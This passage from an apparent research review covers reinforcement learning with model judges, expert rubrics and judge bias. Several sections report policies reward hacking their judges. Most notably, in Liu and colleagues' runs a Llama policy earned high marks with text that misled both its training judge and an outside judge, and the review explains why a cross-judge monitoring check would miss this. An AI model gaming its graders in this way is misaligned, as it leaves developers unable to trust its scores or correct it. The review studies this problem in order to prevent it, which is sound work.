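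For comparison, Ye and Benton trained each policy on an untrained judge that had the expert's grading instructions but none of its ratings. The expert rated the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and its rating rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. They used the last rating before the fall as the method's result. The method recovered 8 per cent of the gap on stories, about 3 points, and 39 per cent on research plans, about 7 points. Before any training, Haiku, the judge for research plans, is much stronger than Qwen, the judge for stories, and they favour this as the explanation for the difference. Another possibility is that Haiku and Opus judge more alike than Qwen and Opus do because they come from the same developer. If so, training with a human expert would be more like the story task.

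They also tried using the expert's feedback to improve the instructions in the policy's prompt, leaving its parameters unchanged. With hundreds to thousands of ratings, this recovered nothing on stories and 25 per cent on plans.

### Stopping to rewrite the rubric

The cheapest way to pass the expert's feedback to the judge is through the judge's prompt. Ye and Benton did this in a loop:

1. The current policy writes new answers, and the expert assesses some of them.
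2. A strong model reads ten answers, each with the expert's assessment and the judge's, and writes a rubric meant to bring the judge's scores closer to the expert's. It does this 20 times for stories and 10 times for plans.
3. The researchers test each rubric on 800 to 960 answers that the expert has rated, and keep the three with the highest advantage correlation. The judge's score is the average over those three rubrics.
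4. The policy trains on the judge, and the expert checks about 100 fresh answers every 50 steps. Once the expert's rating has clearly fallen, the loop starts again from step 1.

The runs stop frequently because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Writing many rubrics from the same ten assessments makes sense because it takes no extra expert time and the rubrics' correlations with the expert varied by about 0.1 in either direction.

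On stories, the loop ran for four rounds, used about 3,000 expert ratings and recovered up to 35 per cent of the gap, or about 14 points. Direct training had used roughly 50 times as many ratings. Almost all the gain came in the first round. In later rounds the judge's scores bunched near the top of the scale even under a new rubric, so they gave the policy little to learn from. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that the more a policy has trained against a judge, the less a change of prompt can correct the judge.

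On research plans, three rounds with about one-thirtieth as many ratings as direct training also recovered about 35 per cent. That is no better than the 39 per cent from the judge with no rubric, and the two differ by less than one point on a 100-point scale.

Showing the judge worked examples was less effective than giving it a rubric. Five complete assessments in the prompt could give the judge a high advantage correlation at the start, but the policy over-optimised against it sooner. Examples specific to each topic did better on stories. With two per topic and about 5,000 ratings in all, they recovered around 35 per cent until about step 700, when the stories suddenly became far too long and switched language. Topic-specific examples gained nothing on research plans.

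How the researchers chose which answers the expert should assess made no difference either. They tried random answers, answers on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and answers on which the judge and expert disagreed most. But a prompt can take in only five to ten assessments, which leaves little room for the choice to matter.

### Fine-tuning on the expert's written assessments

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. Ye and Benton trained the judge to reproduce the expert's complete assessment, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself. They trained the policy on this judge for a fixed number of steps, had the expert assess a batch of the policy's new answers, trained the judge on those assessments too, and then resumed training the policy from where it had stopped. The judges remained reliable enough that the researchers updated them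 on a schedule instead of monitoring for a decline.

| Task and version | Expert assessments before training | Added at each update | Policy steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
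| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

On stories, the heavy version used roughly 50,000 expert ratings, about a third as many as direct training, and the ultra-light version used roughly 7,500, about a twentieth as many as direct training. These totals cover the first batch and three updates. On research plans, full recovery took about a tenth as many ratings as direct training.

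Even the smallest of these budgets, 7,500 ratings, would take human experts between 625 and 1,875 hours at the pace of LMCA's raters, not counting the time to write accompanying critiques. The whole 2026 edition of LMCA has 2,140 ratings.

The first batch has to be big because a small one can make the judge worse. On stories, fine-tuning on a few assessments lowered the advantage correlation below the untrained judge's, and it recovered only with more data and more training passes. The conceptual reasoning judge improved a great deal on 262 ratings, but it outputs only a digit and its developers trained only a small adapter. Ye and Benton trained all of their story judge's parameters to imitate long passages in another model's style, so much of what it learned from a small sample may have been phrasing.

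In a further experiment, the researchers trained a fresh policy on the story judge as it stood after each round. Judges from the second and third rounds brought their policies to the ceiling, but the judge from the first round, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not. A developer who has paid for one run with fresh expert feedback might therefore reuse the judge from that run, at least for policies that begin from the same model.

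All of these results come from one or two runs per method. Runs with identical data but a different random seed (the starting point for the random choices made during training) gave noticeably different results, and over-optimisation set in at different points. Ye and Benton consider this variation small next to the differences between methods. That is reasonable for the gap between 35 and 80 per cent, but less reassuring for the gap between 80 and 100. They attribute the lighter versions' shortfall mainly to training that became unstable in later rounds, which they suggest better settings might prevent.

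### Scores without feedback, and feedback without scores

To find out what the expert's written critiques contributed, Ye and Benton trained a story judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many ratings as in the heavy version. They added an output to the model that predicts the score directly. In every round, the policy over-optimised against this judge within 200 steps (about 13,000 scored stories). Each update brought the judge's advantage correlation back up sharply, but it dropped again within a few hundred steps.

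A likely explanation is that a score of 62 alone doesn't show the reasons for it. In the stories used to train a judge, high marks may correlate with a certain length, rhythm or kind of ending, so the judge can learn to predict marks from those features without assessing whether the plot makes sense. Training the policy with that judge then pushes it towards those features, and they stop predicting quality. A critique identifies specific faults, such as a scene that contradicts an earlier one or a worn-out image, which directs the judge to the faults themselves.

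The comparison changes two things, though. The score-only judge did not learn from the critiques, and it did not write its own critique before giving a score. Either difference could explain its weakness.

Ye and Benton also tried the reverse, feedback with no scores. They gave the judge a story and the expert's critique, and had it write its own assessment and choose its own score. They discarded assessments that referred to the critique, then fine-tuned the judge on the rest with the critique removed from the prompt. This trained the judge to reach the same assessments without the expert's help. The idea is close to Hong and colleagues' use of annotators' reasons. With 3,000 initial assessments and 1,500 per update, the policy recovered about 80 per cent of the gap. The policy did equally well when the judge's prompt also contained the expert's score, and when the judge imitated the expert's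 full text.

The score was probably redundant because the critique already implied it. A reader who knows that one story's plot falls apart and another's holds together can rank the two without scores. This is encouraging for projects with human experts, since LMCA's raters needed hours of discussion to reconcile their scores. But Opus wrote long critiques that were meant to lead up to a score. A sentence or two from a busy specialist would less often be enough to rank the stories.

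### Updating the judge in other ways

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a simulated rater to test how often a judge needs updating. They trained a policy with 9 billion parameters on general prompts such as writing, coding and summarising. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each prompt it picked one of two answers, and the further apart their scores were, the more likely it was to pick the higher-scoring one. When the gap was one point, it did so 73 per cent of the time, so its choices were inconsistent on close calls, as people's are.

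The simplest schedule collected every choice on the untrained policy's answers, fitted the judge once and then trained the policy. The most elaborate one updated both the judge and the policy after every 64 choices, and also selected which answers the rater compared. To do this, the team attached 100 small networks to the judge, each estimating the score separately. From 16 candidate answers to each prompt, they sent the rater the pair for which these estimates disagreed most about the winner.

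This schedule needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the simplest one achieved with 200,000. The paper's headline figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation from fitted curves to a million choices, and no run at that scale supports it.

Earlier methods that updated the model continually tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. If the judge gives an answer a 70 per cent chance of beating its rival, the signals for the pair are +0.2 and −0.2. Adding 0.02, for example, makes them +0.22 and −0.18, so training reinforces the favoured answer slightly more than it suppresses the other.

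Asghari and colleagues benefited from choosing informative pairs, but Ye and Benton gained nothing from choosing informative answers. Scale may explain the difference, since the pairs became thousands of training examples while Ye and Benton's chosen answers only filled a prompt. Asghari and colleagues' rater also gave no reasons, so their savings may not carry over to written feedback.

Rubrics need updating when they stop separating a policy's answers, as in Ye and Benton's later rounds. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics on pairs of answers that the current rubric failed to separate. *CARE* (2026) revises the rubrics during training as new exploits appear, which avoids the expense of fresh human feedback. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads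 the answers that training is currently reinforcing, looks for new ways of exploiting the judge and turns each into a penalty. That saves expert time but depends on a language model recognising what an expert would object to.

### A judge with good agreement and a policy that misleads it

Liu and colleagues kept the judge fixed during policy training and studied which kind of judge holds up best. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for the expert. They chose it partly because its written reasoning is visible. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and they used the roughly 164,000 scores to train judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

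Some of the judges learned to output only a score, and others learned to write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss's reasoning and scores through fine-tuning, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that fell with the square of the difference between their score and gpt-oss's. The penalty was mild (a judge that gave 6 where gpt-oss gave 9 still earned 0.89 out of 1). Reinforcement learning mainly improved formatting, reducing unusable outputs from between 5 and 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

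The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and two small Qwen models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. They computed the judge's score from its digit probabilities, as with the conceptual reasoning judge. During training, gpt-oss periodically rated the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

The table shows how closely the judges agreed with gpt-oss on 738 held-out answers and what happened to the policies. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

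| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss | gpt-oss's rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics written by gpt-oss | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, trained on gpt-oss's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, trained on gpt-oss's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 4B, reasons, but trained only on whether its scores were right | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
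| 8B, reasons, but trained only on whether its scores were right | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |

A developer choosing by agreement alone would pick the 14B score-only judge over the 4B reasoning judge and get a worse policy. The judges' own scores would not have revealed this, because nearly every policy ended with almost the highest possible score from its own judge. Larger score-only judges delayed the decline in policy quality and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the decline. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing drift from the original model at four strengths, and none of them prevented it.

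Agreement was a poor guide, partly because the figure pools answers across prompts, and partly because the test answers came from other models and the policies soon wrote different kinds of answers.

The length of the reasoning mattered too. The full version of the 8B judge averaged 982 tokens of reasoning. A version with 200 tokens trained weaker policies, and one with 43 tokens led to more severe over-optimisation. The reasoning takes a lot of compute. The team set aside four eight-GPU machines to run the judge and another four to train the policy, for about 120 hours per run.

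The policies' rising marks under the reasoning judges were partly misleading. The ratings gpt-oss gave climbed slowly until between step 700 and step 1,000, then much faster. When the researchers read more than 100 of the Llama policy's answers, they found that it was consistently earning its high marks with text that misled the judge instead of with better answers. Some of the slower early rise may have been real improvement, but gpt-oss's ratings did not distinguish that from the effect of misleading text. The judge's instructions already warned it to check for such text, and several rewrites of the instructions did not help.

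The misleading text also won high scores from a judge that had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, against 92.4 for OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, and 36.4 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy scored only 39.1 on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with an 8B judge that reasoned about pairs of answers, also relied on misleading text. It scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. The two small Qwen policies trained with the reasoning judges for single answers did not score as highly, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

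### What the two studies agree on, and where they part

Both studies found that a judge needs the expert's reasoning as well as the expert's verdicts. Liu and colleagues also help with the question that Ye and Benton's score-only judge left open. They found that judges that reasoned at scoring time, but had never seen the expert's reasoning, failed much as the score-only judges did. So writing out an assessment before scoring doesn't protect a judge unless it has learned how the expert assesses.

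Rubrics were disappointing in both studies. Ye and Benton found that they recovered about a third of the gap, and in Liu and colleagues' runs they raised a judge's agreement but did not prevent the decline. A judge given an expert's list of criteria can evidently still misapply it to unfamiliar answers.

Liu and colleagues put much more optimization pressure on their judge than Ye and Benton did. Ye and Benton's story policy wrote 64 stories per step, and they stopped training or updated the judge every few hundred steps. Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 1,024 and trained for 1,200 steps against a fixed judge, so their policies had well over a million scored answers to learn from. That may be why misleading text came to dominate in their runs. Ye and Benton have not tested their judges under comparable pressure.

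Regularly updating the judge would not necessarily have saved Liu and colleagues' policies. New ratings correct a judge where it disagrees with the expert. Once gpt-oss, the stand-in for the expert, was giving high marks to misleading text, its new ratings would have taught the judge to reward that text more confidently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also warns that a policy and its judge can adapt to each other and settle on a better-disguised form of the same exploit.

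The usual safeguard has the same gap. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares its training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family, and treats a widening difference as the sign of reward hacking. It acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth, but argues that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift that judge's scores by a constant amount, and so could not create or hide the widening. That is true of a fixed bias, but in Liu and colleagues' runs the reference judge's error grew as the policy trained, so the two scores rose together and the check would not have flagged a problem.

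For the same reason, a 100 per cent recovery in Ye and Benton's experiments means that the policy's scores from Opus improved as much as they could have by training on Opus directly. Any text that misled Opus would have raised both these scores and the ceiling set by direct training. Measuring how much the stories improved for human readers would require human judgements.

Some teams have started to involve people in these runs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VeriFine for reasoning about driving. When the policy stops improving, a program revises the judge's rubric and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy's reasoning score rose from 68 to 83 with the same training budget.

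## Training runs built on real experts' rubrics and ratings

Runs that use a model in place of an expert can't show what a doctor or a lawyer would have added. Several recent runs have used real specialists, most of whom wrote or shaped rubrics instead of rating answers one by one. This is a more efficient use of their time because a rating covers a single answer, while a criterion such as "recommends only a partial dose at first" applies to every answer the policy writes to that question.

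### Turning rubric items into one score

A judge that works through a rubric produces a list of verdicts, but the training algorithm needs one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, take a weighted average:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The researchers set the weights by hand according to each criterion's label, with 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". A pitfall is a likely mistake, and an answer earns the weight by avoiding it.

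One question in their medical training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A language model turned that reference answer into seven criteria. Suppose the policy writes two answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

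| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says that the blood values mean severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |
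| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Score | 5.3 in all | 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

GRPO would push the policy towards answer A, which gives the patient five times the recommended dose. The ranking depends on one debatable verdict, on the fourth criterion. The full wording of that criterion also calls for the answer to go on to the reduced dose, so a strict judge would fail answer A on it, lowering A's score to 0.38.

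The weighted average lets an answer make up for a dangerous recommendation by collecting points for presentation. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, give a formula that can prevent this by sorting criteria into required, bonus and penalty groups:

$$r=\text{share of required met}+\alpha\,(\text{share of bonus met})-\beta\,(\text{share of penalty criteria broken})$$

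Suppose the optional criterion is a bonus, the pitfall is a penalty and the other five are required, with α at 0.1 and β at 0.5. Answer A then scores 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, and answer B scores 0.4. If β were below 0.3, A would score higher than B again. Mehta and colleagues leave choosing α and β for later work. In their run on written instructions they set both to zero, so the reward was the share of criteria met.

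A judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, presumably because a judge that sees the whole answer can give more weight to a wrong dose than to neat working. But developers can then no longer trace a low score to one criterion. The exact weights seem to matter less than the example suggests. When the researchers removed the four labels, the trained policy scored 38.8 per cent on a medical test, compared with 37.2 per cent with them.

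Splitting criteria too finely causes a similar problem. Mehta and colleagues warn that if each criterion tests the smallest possible fact, confidently wrong answers get partial credit. They recommend making each criterion the smallest unit that is still meaningful. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites a study in which judges that read a detailed rubric as a whole did better than judges that checked one item at a time on tasks where completeness mattered. A judge that checks items separately can miss what the answer leaves out.

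### What a hundred expert grades added at Vanguard

The search-query project at Vanguard got its whole rubric from about 100 expert grades. The four criteria are keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping names and figures (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). The judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the team halves the marks before weighting them. A rewritten query marked 2, 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The rubric counted for 15, 30 or 45 per cent of the reward in different runs, and the rest depended on whether the rewritten query found passages containing the known answer.

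Bansal and colleagues trained a separate policy on each reward and tested all of them on 9,000 further questions:

| Reward in training | Groups of answers with any signal | Answer found in the top three documents |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting, question as typed | not applicable | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score plus expert rubric | 43.9 to 44.6% | 73.6 to 74.0% |

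The graded retrieval score gave the policy something to learn from in six times as many groups as the hit-or-miss reward did, but the resulting policy did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric barely increased the number of such groups, but it improved the results. The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the exact training target. When the team trained on the top ten documents and tested on the top three, the policy without the rubric lost 3.0 percentage points, while the policies with it lost at most 0.4.

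The paper's headline gain of up to 6 per cent is relative to the hit-or-miss run. Compared with no rewriting, the gain is about 2 points for the top three documents and 0.6 for the top ten. The team deliberately put the hit-or-miss run at a disadvantage by switching off a feature that replaces groups with no signal, to show the problem.

It is harder to tell how much the experts contributed. The team trained and tested on general-knowledge questions, not financial ones, and didn't report how many experts took part or what their field was. They describe the criteria in the judge's prompt as a general version for the pilot, which specialists' criteria would replace in an expert field. A language model asked to list the qualities of a good search query might well have produced the same four criteria, and the team did not train a policy on such a list for comparison.

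### Expert-written criteria for everyday professional tasks

Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, a company that sells human-written training data. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing, scheduling and planning, each with 10 to 40 criteria. For each task, one expert wrote the prompt and a reference response, then the criteria. A second expert reviewed the work, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

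The rubric writers also tested each criterion on a model judge. They graded a response by hand and checked that the judge agreed, then edited the response to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion asked for a poem without alliteration, and the judge failed a poem for the words "his heart". The writer reworded the criterion to make clear that it meant the poetic device. These checks probably matter more for training a model than for evaluating one, since a policy that writes thousands of poems will run into the quirks in how the judge reads a criterion.

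Criteria can also reflect a misunderstanding of what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with their Spanish while summarising an economics article in fluent Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. The rubric writers therefore had to read several model responses and restate what the user wanted, and why, before writing any criteria.

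The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge. On held-out prompts, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent. For comparison, a 235-billion-parameter model that the team did not train scored 73.9. Chen and colleagues' survey includes that model when it describes this work as covering models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. The largest model the team trained was GLM 4.6, with 355 billion parameters, which handled customer support in a simulated company. After one pass through the training tasks, it solved 36.8 per cent of held-out tasks, up from 25.4.

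Both models also improved on tests written by other groups. The small model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, Meta's test of instruction following, and 10.1 on a test of long conversations, although it had trained only on single prompts. GLM 4.6 gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. Each test has its own grading method, so the gains can't come only from learning which answers GPT-5-mini scores highly. The small model's figures come from one training run, and the paper gives no estimate of how much a second run would differ.

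The paper has no training run that pairs the same prompts with model-written criteria, so it can't show how much the experts added. It makes a looser comparison with Meta's training method, which used human-written prompts and model-written criteria. Meta's method gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, and Surge's gained 8.4. The two projects started from different models and trained them differently, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

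A smaller run shows how cheap judging is once the criteria exist. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 320 AdvancedIF prompts, with an average of seven expert-curated criteria each and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the judge. Scoring about 12,800 answers (five passes, with eight answers per prompt in each) cost about $12. At the pace of LMCA's raters, people would have needed more than 1,000 hours.

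The judge's average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. A fall in the judge's own score points to unstable training rather than over-optimisation. The researchers reported the best of ten saved versions of the policy, chosen by its score on the 81 held-out prompts, so that score somewhat overstates the method's performance.

### Physicians' rubrics against models' rubrics

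According to Chen and colleagues' survey, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, the test of medical conversations. The criteria cover 5,000 conversations, with about ten for each. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used 3,500 of these conversations to compare the physicians' criteria with criteria that language models had written for the same conversations. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times, with rewards based on the physicians' criteria in one run and on the language models' criteria in others, and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every reinforcement learning run.

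| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, no judge | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on the physicians' criteria did no better than training on criteria a model derived from reference answers. This is surprising because the test uses physicians' criteria, which should favour a policy trained on rubrics of the same kind. The 1.1-point gap is too small to show that the model's criteria were better. Another of the paper's experiments with model-written rubrics based on reference answers scored 37.2, so results for this type of rubric can vary by more than 1.1 points.

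A rubric derived from a good reference answer contains an expert's knowledge. In the bicarbonate example, the 150 mEq figure came from the reference answer, and the model only had to turn it into a criterion. A physician can probably write one good answer faster than ten criteria, so a project with limited expert hours may do better to collect answers.

Rubrics that models wrote without a reference answer did slightly worse. The policy scored 34.2 with GPT-4o's rubrics, within a point of its score with the physicians' rubrics, and between 31.1 and 32.7 with other models' rubrics. On these conversations, the physicians' rubrics raised the score by about half a point to four points over rubrics a model wrote unaided. All of these runs scored far higher than the run with no rubric, so having specific criteria for each question mattered more than who wrote them. A fixed list of generic criteria,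 such as "response is concise", also did worse than criteria written for each question. The Vanguard rubric was a fixed list too, but every prompt there asked for the same kind of work.

Mehta and colleagues, however, cite RubricBench, a benchmark on which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones with the same judge. Both findings can be true because RubricBench measures whether the judge reaches the right verdict, while Gunjal and colleagues measured how good the trained policy became. As the earlier evidence on ties showed, a less accurate judge can sometimes train an equally good policy. GPT-4o-mini may also apply a model's plainly worded criteria more reliably than a physician's, which would hide some of the physicians' advantage.

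How much an expert adds probably depends on how often models are wrong about the subject. Common medical questions are well covered in models' training text, but conceptual arguments are harder. Claude Opus 4 accepted the mistaken critique in LMCA about deriving "ought" from "is", so a rubric it wrote for that item might well have rewarded the mistake. Nobody has repeated the HealthBench comparison on arguments of this kind.

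Some projects divide the work between models and experts. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a method in which a model drafts the rubric, experts revise it once, and model judges then apply it at scale. Experts also agreed with each other more when they shared such a rubric. Another project draws its medical criteria from records of what happened to real patients rather than from physicians' opinions.

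### Court sentences in place of ratings

Experts also record their judgement in their ordinary work, and a developer can use that record as a reward without paying raters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, trained a model to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. They used 80 per cent of their main dataset of 82,138 cases for training, and each case includes the sentence the court imposed.

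The policy, Qwen3-8B, reads the facts of a case, lists the factors that should affect the sentence, looks up statutes and guidelines, and proposes a prison term. It receives a reward of 0.8 if the term falls in the same band as the court's, out of ten bands running from six months or less to more than ten years. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, adds up to 0.2 for the list of factors, based on whether the facts support each one.

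In one of their cases, a man named Deng obtained 50,000 yuan by falsely claiming to own timber. He confessed, repaid the victim and was forgiven. Local guidelines in Hunan province class that sum as "huge", which sets a sentencing range of three to ten years, and the court gave him three. A policy could reach three years by luck while missing the guideline or inventing a factor, and the LLM judge's part of the reward is meant to catch such errors.

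The weights also limit the damage a bad judge can do. A correct band earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so the judge can only change the order of answers that are both right or both wrong. Bansal and colleagues' blend is a weaker safeguard of the same kind, since part of that reward depends on finding a known answer. Open-ended work such as philosophical critiques has no such safeguard, because there is no outcome to score against.

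The researchers compared training with and without the judge on a second set of 1,698 cases. The version with the judge was ahead by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points at five points in training, though all five readings come from the same pair of runs. The fully trained policy put 44.3 per cent of these cases in the right band, compared with 37.6 per cent for the same model fine-tuned on the training cases without reinforcement learning. Accuracy here means agreement with the courts, so a policy trained this way will also learn any bias or regional habit in their sentencing.

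Three legal experts from leading law schools took part only to check the judge. Each of them marked the factor lists for 200 cases from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared the judges' marks with the experts' combined mark:

| Compared with the experts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The experts with each other | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 |

The choice of judge mattered, and GPT-4o, the best-known model, did worst. The researchers suggest that it may have seen less Chinese legal text. Qwen3-32B's figure looks close to the experts' own, but a combined mark is easier to match than one person's. The test also had only one list of factors for each case, so it doesn't measure agreement within a prompt, which GRPO depends on.

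### What companies report about their own graders

Companies describe much the same division of labour in their training, with people writing criteria or labelling examples and a model doing the grading. Meta went further than most by training a dedicated grader. Mehta and colleagues report that a general-purpose model agreed with human graders on AdvancedIF criteria with an F1 score of 0.515, where 1 is perfect agreement, while Meta's fine-tuned grader reached 0.728. In their survey, Chen and colleagues credit the dedicated grader with making the judge's blind spots much harder to exploit.

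OpenAI has described safety-training rewards that split the desired behaviour into small statements, which developers can combine in different ways. The survey reports that this greatly reduced needless refusals while keeping the model helpful. DeepSeek used rubrics to train its graders as well as its policies. Training for DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), its system for mathematical proofs, checks both whether answers are correct and whether the criteria justify the grader's criticisms.

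The survey also describes DR Tulu, an open project that trains models to write research reports. Its developers have a model write new negative rules during training, as the policy finds ways to satisfy the existing criteria without doing the work. Fixed rubrics cannot be updated this way, so Mehta and colleagues, who use them, rely on testing the criteria before training and on using a judge from a different model family than the policy.

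Some of these accounts come from companies with a commercial stake in the results. Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, concludes that expert-written criteria are worth their cost. Scale AI also sells human-labelled data, but it found that physicians' rubrics had no advantage over a model's. That result is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

### Who assessed the trained models

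The experts in these projects contributed before or alongside the training, and models did most of the assessment afterwards:

| Training run | What the experts supplied | Judge in training | Policy | Assessment of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Grades and explanations for about 100 rewrites | A fixed language model | Qwen3-1.7B | Known answers; two other judge models |
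| Mehta and colleagues, instructions | 1,000 prompts with criteria | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | Held-out criteria; two outside tests graded by models |
| Mehta and colleagues, customer support | Criteria for simulated tasks | GPT-5-mini | GLM 4.6 | Held-out tasks; three outside tests of tool use |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Criteria for 402 prompts | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Qwen3-4B | Held-out criteria; a test that programs can check |
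| Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' rubrics | Criteria for 3,500 conversations | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Physicians' criteria, applied by GPT-4o-mini |
| Chen, Li and colleagues, sentencing | Marks on 200 cases, to check the judge | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Court sentences |

The HealthBench comparison is the most vulnerable to a policy exploiting its judge, because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the test. A policy that had learned to phrase its answers so that GPT-4o-mini ticked a criterion would keep that advantage at test time, even though physicians wrote the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also used a multiple-choice science test, which provides some check on this problem. Their rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on the judge's overall marks by up to 7 per cent on that test, but it can't show whether the medical advice improved.

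Bansal and colleagues checked this more carefully, by having two judge models from other families, neither of which had seen the rubric, score the final answers from 1 to 10. Including the rubric in the reward raised the average score by about a tenth of a point, and both judges scored every policy trained with the rubric above the one trained without it. This check works only if the outside judges don't share the training judge's mistakes. That condition can fail, as Liu and colleagues' policies misled a judge that had not been used to train them.

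None of the assessments in the table had specialists compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's without knowing which was which. Mehta and colleagues came closest, inspecting pairs of answers from before and after training. They saw no systematic decline in quality, but they give no figures for this and don't say who read the answers or whether those readers knew which model wrote which.

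A blind comparison would take much less work than writing the rubrics did. Surge AI's experts wrote something like 20,000 criteria for their training set. For the comparison, experts could read two answers to each of 100 held-out prompts, one from each model and in random order, and choose the better one. If training had changed nothing, the trained model would win about 50 times, give or take 5, so 60 or more wins would be good evidence of improvement. At the pace of LMCA's raters, the reading would take about 17 to 50 hours. Detecting a win rate of 55 per cent would take about 400 pairs and 67 to 200 hours.

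Experts who simply choose the better answer can also notice faults that no criterion mentions. Chen and colleagues' survey cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is a possible standard of quality that the list fails to capture entirely. Training on the list doesn't reward a policy for meeting that standard, and a judge that grades by the same list can't detect the failure.

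## Judge bias and how much of it the trained model inherits

A judge can miss something experts care about, and it can also reward things they don't. Errors with no pattern partly cancel over a long training run. Errors that all lean the same way add up, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Researchers call a consistent error of this kind a bias, and the common ones in language-model judges are:

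- Position bias: when comparing two answers, the judge favours one because of its place in the prompt.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias: the judge favours longer answers regardless of what the extra words add.
- Style bias: the judge favours a confident tone, neat formatting or polished prose over better content.
- Self-preference bias: the judge favours text that it wrote, or that a similar model wrote.
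- Leniency: the judge's marks are too high overall, or it avoids the bottom of the scale.

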